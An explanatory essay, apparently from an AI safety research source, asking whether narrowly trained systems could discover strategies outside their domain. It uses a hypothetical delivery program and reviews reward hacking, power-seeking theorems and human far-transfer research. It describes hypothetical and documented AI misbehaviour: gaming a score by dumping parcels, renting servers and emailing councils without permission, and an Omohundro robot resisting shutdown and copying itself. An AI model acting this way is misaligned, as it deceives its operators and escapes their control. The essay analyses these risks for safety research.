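# Can narrowly trained AI systems discover strategies outside their training domain?

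## What counts as a narrow system finding a strategy outside its domain?

Narrow AI is software that does one specific task, or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, defines it in roughly this way, in contrast to general-purpose AI. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest in *On the creation of narrow AI* that an ecosystem of narrow tools may lower the risk of people losing control of AI. This argument is weaker if a narrow system can discover that the best way to do its task is to act outside its domain, for example by acquiring computing power or influencing people.

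Suppose a parcel company uses a program to plan its deliveries. Each morning the program reads the day's addresses, the traffic forecast and the list of vans, then gives every driver a route and every customer a two-hour arrival window. The company scores the program by the share of delivered parcels that arrived within their window. Its engineers expect a high score to come from good routes, but parcels are also late for reasons that have little to do with routes. The depot may be short of vans, roadworks may close the ring road, or the route calculation may finish ten minutes after the drivers should have left. Easing any of these problems would also raise the score.

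An optimizer is a process or system that searches for outputs that score highly on some measure. Evolution and route planners are examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the search happen inside the system and that the system explicitly represent the measure. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because although it keeps water in the bottle very well, its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for network settings that score well. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, if it plans, or it may be more like the bottle cap, with a set of learned responses that training kept because they scored well.

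The training domain is the range of situations, observations and actions that occur in training, which for the delivery program means streets, parcels and vans. An instrumental strategy is a course of action that helps to reach some other goal, as saving money helps to buy a house. It is cross-domain if it works through things outside the domain that the designers built the system for. Getting the neighbouring depot to lend six vans would count, but avoiding left turns at rush hour would not. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives reason to gather resources in this way. That is a claim about which strategies would be useful, and whether a narrow system could ever discover one is a separate question.

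### How the delivery program might learn

The engineers could start with an untrained network and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The program would schedule thousands of simulated days, with each day's punctuality as its reward.

Or they could start with a large language model. Its developer has already put it through pretraining, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns patterns from a huge and varied body of text. The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, here perhaps the routes of experienced dispatchers. Developers also use RL at this stage. According to Michaud and colleagues, most domain-specific models today are fine-tuned general models, though there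 are notable exceptions.

Either way, the program may raise its score without doing what the company intended. Because the score counts only delivered parcels, the program could load parcels for awkward rural addresses onto vans that are already too full to reach them. Those parcels return to the depot and aren't counted, so measured punctuality rises. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

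Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π. Let J₁(π) be how well the policy does by the score, and J₂(π) how well it does by the designer's real aims. The two measures are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that moving from π to π′ improves the score and makes things worse. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. A score that rewards only the attic and the bedroom turns out to be safe, since no gain in the score ever leaves the owner worse off. A score that rewards only the attic is hackable: it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1 to the owner) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (worth 2).

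Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that act at random with any probabilities, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. The definition is conservative because it counts a pair as hackable if any change of policy would raise one measure and lower the other, whether or not training would find that change. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect a narrow reward to produce narrow behaviour by itself.

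### Four senses of "narrow"

When people call a system narrow, they may mean that it was trained on a narrow reward, that its training data came from one kind of task, that it has few observations and actions available, or that its owner permits only one use. A system can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue similarly that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a great many dimensions, with no principled way to combine them into a single scale.

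A chess program trained from nothing is narrow in all four senses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which began with random settings and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Its input was a stack of eight-by-eight grids that encoded the last eight positions and a few facts such as castling rights. Its output was a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves, and its reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing any.

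DeepMind, the company behind AlphaZero, used the same learning method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate instance for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

*Generalization or Memorization* (2026) describes C1-4B, a language model fine-tuned on chess. Its developers took Qwen3-4B, a small general model, trained it on a large sample of chess puzzles, and then applied RL with a yes-or-no reward for choosing the move that Stockfish rated best. That reward is at least as narrow as AlphaZero's, but the model's pretraining was broader, and it can output any text, not just chess moves.

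Chess training need not erase a model's other abilities, either. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a larger model of the same family, after fine-tuning on chess, improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and AIME2025, a competition mathematics benchmark.

A system's permitted use can be narrow even when nothing else about the system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the case of a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose system. Such a chatbot stays on the subject of refunds mostly because of instructions and filters.

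| System | Reward | Training data | Observations and actions | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess version | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Language model fine-tuned on chess | Narrow in the last stage | Broad, then narrow | Broad: any text | Narrow |
| Customer-service chatbot on a general model | Broad | Broad | Depends on the tools it has | Narrow |
| Delivery program trained in a simulator | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
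| Delivery program built on a language model, with email and a server account | Narrow in the last stage | Broad, then narrow | Broad | Narrow |

Limits on observations and actions seem the firmest of the four, because they hold whatever the system has learned. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization*, an entry in the research group's wiki, bases a hypothesis on such limits: an optimizer could be arbitrarily strong and still act on only part of the world's state, much as a wire can carry dangerous amounts of energy that engineers know will stay in the wire. The theory needed to support this hypothesis is still missing.

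A system's domain is hard to define partly because useful outputs have effects beyond the channel that carries them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the most profitable policy for a trading program might be illegal market manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders only to mislead others and then cancels them. Every order would go through the program's permitted channel, and the harm would come from how other traders interpret it.

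### Outside the design or outside the training

Many of the best-known surprising strategies that AI systems have found are within their training domain. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe several in *AI Finds A Way*. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded with the game's points circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the dungeon game NetHack, agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging the enemy let enemy shields regrow and then damaged them again.

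The designers did not intend any of this, but the lagoon, the monsters and the shields were all part of the game, and the agents encountered them repeatedly in training. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints, though they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. In both cases, the agent typically finds the exploit during training and the reward reinforces it.

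A strategy is outside the training distribution, the range of situations that training presents, when it depends on situations or means that training never offered. If the delivery program dumps rural parcels, it has only departed from the design. If it trained in a simulator with no city council and then wrote to the council about roadworks in real use, it would also have left the training distribution. Leaving the distribution is not bad in itself, since a newly built suburb is also outside it and the engineers would want the program to cope there.

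The training domain is harder to define for language models because pretraining covers so much. If a model is fine-tuned on chess puzzles that never reward cheating, its pretraining text still very probably includes stories about players who cheated. A claim that such a model "went beyond its training" by cheating is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether "training" means pretraining or fine-tuning.

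### Three routes to a cross-domain strategy

A system can arrive at a strategy outside its domain by selection, generalization or planning. All three require that the system's outputs can affect the outside world, but their other requirements differ.

Selection requires training to produce a strategy by accident and then reward it. Suppose the company lets RL continue on live deliveries. The program can mark a route as urgent, and at first it does so more or less at random. Each mark sends an alert to the duty manager, who borrows a van from the next depot. Punctuality improves on those days, so marking becomes more likely, and by spring the program marks nearly everything. It now obtains vans by alarming a manager, though the network doesn't need to represent managers, alarm or the other depot. The training process made use of the link between the alert and the score, as the designer's search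 did for the bottle cap. Skalse and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a circuit evolved to pick up radio signals from nearby computers when it should have had its own oscillator.

Trial and error can reward only what has already happened, so by the time selection has established a strategy, that strategy is already part of the training distribution, however far it is from what the designers intended. The program could not have found this strategy in the simulator, because the simulator has no manager. Long strategies are also hard to find by trial and error, because every step has to occur by chance before the reward arrives. According to Dharna and colleagues, learning agents win NetHack so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives no usable learning signal.

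Generalization requires a learned habit that carries over to new settings. Suppose the company's language model was first trained on programming tasks, in which slow jobs finished sooner whenever it started more servers. The company then fine-tunes it on delivery examples, none of which involve servers, and gives it a server account. On the first busy morning in December, the route calculation runs slowly, and the model starts forty servers at the company's expense.

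A habit carried into a new domain may not help there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. A carried-over habit counts as a cross-domain strategy only if it serves the goal in the new domain. Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for skills carrying over to tasks that share little with the practised one, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

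Planning can find an outside strategy without a lucky accident or a suitable habit, but it requires a search through possible actions and knowledge that represents the outside option. AlphaZero does search, simulating 800 lines of play for each move in training. But every position it considers follows from the last by the rules of chess, so more search would never turn up the option of distracting the opponent.

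The delivery program built on a language model is better placed to find a strategy outside its domain than the simulator-trained version. It may have learned in pretraining that councils reschedule roadworks when enough residents complain. Given the goal of punctuality and the records of late arrivals, it could work out that the ring road is the main cause of the delays and then write the complaints itself. Without an email account, it could still suggest complaining in its daily report to the manager, who has one. The simulator-trained version would have no use for an email account, because nothing in its training represents a council or a complaint.

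The routes can also lead to one another. If the complaints improve punctuality, further RL makes complaining more likely, and a later version of the program may complain out of habit even when the ring road is clear.

A system may even learn to plan when nobody designed it to. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a network that runs its own search, because searching helps with the task, but they say the conditions under which this happens are very poorly understood. A planner that emerged from training on delivery data alone could still plan only with what it had learned about the world from that data. That might include more than streets and vans, since live delivery records carry traces of roadworks, school holidays and the manager's working hours, even if no column is labelled as such.

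## Do the arguments for instrumental goals apply to a narrow system?

Steve Omohundro opened his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would have reason to do these things even without a desire for power, because it can't win games while switched off and could look further ahead with more computing power.

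AlphaZero has much the same goal as Omohundro's robot but does none of this, because it doesn't know about switches, other computers or people, and has no way to act on them. A narrow goal therefore doesn't prevent such behavior by itself, and the arguments that followed Omohundro's apply to a narrow system only to the extent that it can find and use things outside its domain.

### The same means for different ends

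The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the general thesis in the paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) restates his definition of a convergent instrumental goal as something that would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. The usual candidates include staying in operation, acquiring resources and information, reasoning better and preserving one's present goals. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to preserve that goal, because it can expect fewer paperclips if someone rewrites it to dislike them.

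Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this definition combines two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

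A simpler reason a narrow system may not pursue something useful is that it has no concept of it. Unlike Thorstad, who knows what a bank is, the delivery program trained in a simulator has no concept of the next depot, even though six more vans would be useful.

### Bostrom's argument about tools

One proposal for avoiding instrumental goals is to build tools, meaning software that suggests a plan or design and leaves people to carry it out. Bostrom replied in *Superintelligence* that a powerful enough search can still be dangerous. When the software searches for a plan that meets a user's criterion for success, the plan that scores best may meet it in a way that the user never imagined and would not want. Bostrom's evidence for such surprising answers included evolved hardware, such as a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The search process can also cause trouble.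 A sophisticated search plans its own work, such as which areas to explore and how to use its computing time. The best way to find an answer might begin with getting more computers and stopping anyone who could interrupt, and a tool that did this would be acting like an agent.

How far this argument applies depends on the power of the search, which plans the software can output, and how it scores them. If a route planner can output only an assignment of parcels to vans, more computing time will only get the company a better assignment. If it can output any English text, the possible outputs include a useful letter to the council and an enormous number of useless ones. To pick out the useful letter, the software needs a model of how councils respond to letters.

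The exception is a search that tests its candidates in the real world, because then the software doesn't need a model. The evolved circuit came from such a search, and the evolutionary algorithm had been given no information about radio. Bostrom's argument is therefore strong when a tool has broad knowledge or runs real-world trials, and weak otherwise. Similarly, a search can begin by getting more computers only if that is one of its available steps. AlphaZero has a little control over its own search, since it runs more simulations on promising moves, but it cannot request another processor.

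### Two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes instrumental convergence using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. The paper holds the environment fixed, varies the reward function, and works out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

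Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to end state A. The second leads to a landing, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent stays permanently in the end state it reaches, and only that state's reward matters to it. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The best state is therefore behind the second door with probability 3/4, so an optimal agent takes that door three times out of four, even though it gets no reward for having more choices.

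Turner and colleagues' argument does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 10 falls on A in 6 of these and behind the second door in the other 18. "Most" in their theorems refers to this kind of count. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Models like this one often represent shutdown as a single end state, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements.

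They define the power of a state *s* by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

V*(*s*, γ) is the total reward that the best policy for *R* collects from *s* onward, where a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times its face value, for some γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. The landing has a power of 3/4, the expected highest of three draws. (This equals the probability above only because the distribution is uniform.)

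The definition of power does not imply that seeking power is optimal. In Turner and colleagues' counterexample, one path leads to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The first path has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the best end state is one of the two it reaches sooner.

### Deleting the outside options

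The four end states could stand for four ways of running the depot. In A, the delivery program fixes every van's round in advance. In B, it keeps some vans in reserve. In C, it has borrowed six vans from the next depot, and in D, it has rented forty servers. With all four in the model, the second door is best with probability 3/4. Without C and D, the outside options, each door leads to one end state, and the probability falls to 1/2. The theorem then implies nothing about borrowing vans or renting servers, because those states are no longer in the model and no rearrangement of the rewards can put the 10 on them.

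Power in this sense is always power over the states in the model. Chess has a similar notion in mobility, the number of moves open to a player. A program that favors high mobility keeps more options open, but they are all chess moves. Similarly, a delivery program trained in a simulator might well learn to hold vans in reserve near the ring road. This would be power-seeking under the formal definition, though the engineers would probably consider it good planning.

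Whether the theorem applies depends on whether the model describes the program's actual situation or only what the program knows about it. If the finished program has a server account, an accurate model has to include rented servers, even if the program knows nothing about them. The theorem then applies again, but only to an optimal policy, which exploits every option in the environment, including those that no real learner would find. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, since some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would call a ticket buyer powerful for that reason.

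In an appendix they therefore define power relative to the best policy that the agent knows about. Their example has five end states, two to the left and three to the right. Two of the states on the right can each be reached only by one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores at random soon finds the other three states but will practically never find these two. With uniform rewards, its power at the start is 3/4, whereas an agent that knew about all five states would have 5/6. It also gains more usable power by going left, where it knows about two end states, than by going right, where it knows about one. A program trained in a simulator is in the same position regarding everything outside the simulator.

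*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) brings the theory closer to trained systems by no longer assuming that they act optimally. It calls a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can change the kind of outcome it brings about. For example, if Pac-Man goes left he dies, and if he goes right he can reach a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, two make death the best and four make a fruit the best. In general, if every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to the larger set, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. The condition holds for optimal planners and for some procedures that learn by trial and error, but not for a procedure that makes the same choice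 under every setting.

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Rewards for items elsewhere cannot retarget it because it never encounters them. An algorithm that explores three rooms further finds a sword as well as a key, and swapping the rewards for the two is enough to make it leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

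But poor exploration is only one reason a system might never leave the first room. AlphaZero explores chess very well, but nothing it does in training takes it outside the game. Better exploration makes a narrow system more retargetable within its training domain, but it matters outside that domain only if the system's actions in training can take it there.

### What the theorems predict about one system

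Suppose the outside options are in the model and within reach. Tarsney asks what can then be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown. The agent chooses between branches of a decision tree, each of which offers a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney proves that if one branch offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If that branch extends the other's set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it.

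Most real choices give up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, no measure of power can both rank all possible situations and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With four outcomes, his proof compares two offers. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and get the other three with equal probability. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0) does better with the first offer, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. If the agent values only one of the four, it does better with the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

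Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. A delivery program is far from having such power. Borrowing vans costs money, annoys staff at the next depot and may lead an engineer to investigate the program, and Tarsney's ranking doesn't settle trade-offs of this sort.

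Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who choose reward functions with some judgment rather than rearranging them. In his 2026 paper he adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would have done if those values were rearranged. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. By the counting argument, most agents should then prefer Dreamland, which would give designers an easy fix. But if a sensible agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

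This seems right, and it also applies to the two doors. If we split A into ten end states that differ only in the colour of the vans, and treat every end state as equally likely to be best, the best state is behind the first door with probability 10/13.

However, we don't need a theorem about most reward functions to assess a particular narrow system. The parcel company knows its program's reward and can see that more vans would raise punctuality. Thorstad's criticism weakens the general prediction but doesn't give this company much reassurance. The company needs to know whether the program could discover that more vans would help, and whether it would act on that discovery.

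A different objection is that specialized means usually serve a goal better than general power does. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that a capable system could use both, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in less important ways. But they are discussing systems superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Their reply relies on the system having many available actions, so the objection is stronger for a system with few.

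### General search or learned tactics?

A language model fine-tuned on deliveries already contains information about councils and rented servers. Whether it would use that information to get parcels delivered on time depends on the kind of process that training has produced.

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (John Wentworth, 2022) argues that varied training favours general-purpose search, a process that takes in any problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan. Such a search can start by ignoring most constraints, rather than listing whole plans and testing each one. For example, a person planning a trip to the grocery store may first look for a free hour in a tight calendar, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. This method produces rules of thumb in almost any field, so a search can be both general and efficient. The search can also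 call itself to solve a subproblem, as when planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle starts with finding a route to Sacramento.

He expects training to produce this because one reusable search procedure needs fewer of a network's parameters than a separate method for each problem. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. In a comment on the post, Ivan Vendrov objected that training favours small parameter values, not short programs, and that engineers could shrink large models much further if most of their parameters were free. Vendrov still came to see learned search as more likely than he had thought, because of the general recipe for rules of thumb.

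*Context-dependent consequentialism* is an unfinished dialogue between two researchers about a similar question. They discuss whether an AI system that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project would break into a server if it ran short of GPUs, the chips that do the computing. One of them, Matt, thinks it might know exactly how to break in and still never consider it. He thinks a system can know about many domains without pursuing goals in all of them. For example, it could look ahead when it chooses chess moves but merely repeat jokes it has heard. He also thinks a system that learned from human researchers might combine their tactics in new ways without straying far from them.

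The other researcher answers that a system that does research well has learned, in thousands of contexts, to identify what it lacks and get it, and that a shortage of GPUs is just another gap of this kind. The researcher also argues that any truly novel project has more than ten parts that are further from the training data than finding GPUs. Matt has no refutation ready, but he points out that a model's recall can be patchy. For example, a model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her son when given her name.

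Neither argument for generality carries over easily to a program trained only on deliveries. johnswentworth's argument requires a wide variety of training problems, and Matt's opponent assumes a system capable of original research. Both arguments are stronger for the fine-tuned language model, whose pretraining may have supplied that variety. Tactics learned without planning may still be unsafe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that training selects habits for their usefulness, and gathering resources is often useful. For example, the program that learned to mark every route as urgent got its extra vans without any planning.

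The dialogue suggests testing whether a system keeps pursuing its goal when it meets obstacles unlike any in its training. The company could remove every mention of servers, letters and borrowed vans from the fine-tuning data, and use separate questions to confirm that the model knows such things could help. It could then create several kinds of shortage and block the first remedy the model tries. If the model kept finding outside help by means it had never practised, that would be evidence for general search. If it coped with unfamiliar road closures but only ever changed routes, despite being able to explain how a dispatcher might borrow a van, that would be evidence for context-bound tactics.

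A single success would be weak evidence, because pretraining text surely includes stories about people who borrowed vans. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since the model might have found the option and rejected it as overstepping.

Looking inside the network could help distinguish these cases. Matt proposes training a model to run some complex algorithm, then training it to answer "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah", and checking whether the network has modified the algorithm or bypassed it. He is more than 80 percent confident that it would usually bypass it, and his opponent came to agree for a single word but not for longer behaviour. A network that uses general-purpose search should also have an internal representation of the current goal that feeds one shared planner. If researchers altered that representation, the model's plans should change in every context. If the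 plans changed in only one context, that would be evidence for Matt's view.

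## What does research on human learning show about far transfer?

Matt's view that an AI system's skills may stay tied to the contexts in which it learned them resembles a much older idea in psychology. Schools long taught Latin partly in the hope that it would sharpen pupils' reasoning in other subjects. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran a small-scale test of whether training on one task improves performance on others. They had people guess the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and told them the true area after each guess. Before and after this training, the same people guessed the areas of other shapes without being told the answers.

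In Thorndike and Woodworth's experiment, practice at estimating the areas of rectangles helped less with other shapes than with rectangles, and it helped more when a shape resembled the ones in training. Accuracy was uneven even within the training range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for areas of 42. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements.

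An element could be an idea as well as a perception. For example, someone who learns from rectangles that they usually guess too low can make the same correction for triangles. Counting ideas as elements makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any two tasks share something if described abstractly enough. The theory makes a firm prediction only if the researcher says in advance which elements count.

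Psychologists now contrast far transfer with near transfer, which is transfer between closely related tasks. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) gives driving one's own car and then another model as an example of near transfer. Getting better at Latin by learning mathematics would be far transfer.

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that the term "far transfer" covers too many kinds of difference. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions, six of which describe the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since learning, the purpose (schoolwork or play, for example), whether people work alone or together, and the medium, such as writing or handling objects. The other three describe what transfers: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement researchers measure, and the demands on memory. These demands are greater when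 a person has to realize unprompted that an old lesson applies than when a teacher has just mentioned it.

### Having an idea and noticing that it applies

This last difference was very large in a series of experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980), reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*. The experiments used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The doctor can destroy the tumour safely by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at it.

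Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general therefore sends small groups down different roads so that they reach the fortress at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the directions the rays can come from.

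In one experiment, students worked from booklets, and those given a story could look back at it and knew that it might contain a hint. Of the 50 students given no story, 8 percent found the converging rays. Of those given the fortress story, 76 percent found at least part of the solution. Another group read about a general who sends his troops down the same roads to put on a parade that the whole country can see, and 49 percent of them found at least part of the solution. The troops move the same way in both stories, but the parade story has no target to destroy or surroundings to protect, so it has fewer elements in common with the medical problem.

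Gick and Holyoak then removed the hint for some students. They told 27 students that the session had two parts, a memory test for stories and a problem-solving task. Everyone memorized three stories, one of them about the fortress, and then tried the radiation problem. Twelve students were told that one of the stories might help, and eleven of them (92 percent) found the solution. Only three of the fifteen who got no hint (20 percent) did. Two of those three gave only part of the solution and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps one student in fifteen noticed the analogy and used it successfully.

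Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because both groups remembered about three quarters of the fortress story. After learning from the hint only that one of the stories was useful, almost everyone could work out which one it was and how it applied.

The groups were small, and the gap was narrower in other versions of the experiment. When 17 students memorized only the fortress story, seven solved the problem without a hint and six more solved it with one. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 percent of participants in Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 studies typically solved the problem with no story, 30 percent with a story but no hint, and another 50 percent after the hint. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt also found that students did significantly better with a hint.

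Gick and Holyoak found that people were no more likely to recognize the solution to a problem in a story when they had already tried to solve the problem. They had 20 students work on the radiation problem for ten minutes before reading the fortress story, which they presented as a separate task. Two students solved the problem before the story. Seven more solved it afterwards without a hint, which was no better than in the group that read the story first.

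Abstract understanding seems to help more. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that in the 1983 study, transfer depended on the quality of the schema people had formed. A schema is a general description of the problem and its solution, such as "when one large force would do damage on the way, send several small ones from different sides". Someone who remembers the story this way has less to translate when the new problem is about rays.

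Analogies can also mislead. In another of the 1980 experiments, students first suggested their own ways to capture the fortress. Of the 24 who proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road, ten later proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with only three of the other 21 students. Spreading the treatment out doesn't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

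Even a good analogy can make people less likely to suggest other solutions. In the booklet experiment, students given the fortress story offered an average of 1.17 ideas besides the converging rays, while students given no story offered 2.12. Only 2 percent of the fortress group suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 percent of those given no story. The fortress group may have stopped looking once they had a good answer.

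### Does chess make children cleverer?

Gick and Holyoak studied whether people carry one idea from a story to a problem. A larger literature is about whether weeks or months of practice at something demanding can improve thinking in general. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on measures of cognitive ability. Playing chess may improve cognitive ability, but the difference could also arise because clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

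Training experiments can separate these explanations. Sala and Gobet pooled experiments on children and young adolescents who received chess lessons, music lessons or training in working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Compared with control groups, the children improved on tests of cognitive and academic skills by 0.34 standard deviations after chess, 0.16 after music and 0.12 after working-memory training. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the chess gain would be about five points.

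The average effects of music and working-memory training were much larger in studies that compared the trained children with a passive control group, which received no special activity, than in studies with an active control group. Active control groups did something else that was new and engaging, so that they too could expect to benefit and enjoy the attention. The effect of music lessons was 0.25 against passive controls and 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Only one chess experiment had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10.

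Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by 0.46 against passive controls and 0.44 against active ones. Using active controls, which are the better comparison, removed most of the far transfer but left near transfer almost unchanged.

Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, extended this work to adults, older people and other kinds of training. For each experiment they calculated an effect size, *g*, which is roughly

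*g* = (gain of the trained group − gain of the control group) / standard deviation before training.

If the trained group gains six IQ points and the control group gains three, *g* is 3/15, or 0.2. An ordinary meta-analysis averages such effects and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Sala and colleagues ran a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of several meta-analyses and estimates how much they would differ by chance alone. It included 14 meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants.

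Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias. If researchers tend to publish only positive results, the small studies they publish will show unusually large effects, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. In their main method, Sala and colleagues fit a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, then used the line to estimate the effect that a study with a standard error of zero would find.

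Their first model covers near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The second covers far transfer from the same training to abilities such as reasoning, processing speed and language. The third adds far transfer from video games, music, chess and exergames (games that combine mental training with exercise). The average effects were as follows.

| Model | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected |
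|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

After both corrections, near transfer still varied between groups and was largest in typically developing children. For far transfer, the ten meta-analyses in the third model gave corrected averages between −0.03 and 0.02. These results vary less than would be expected from chance alone, so there is no sign that any programme works better than the others.

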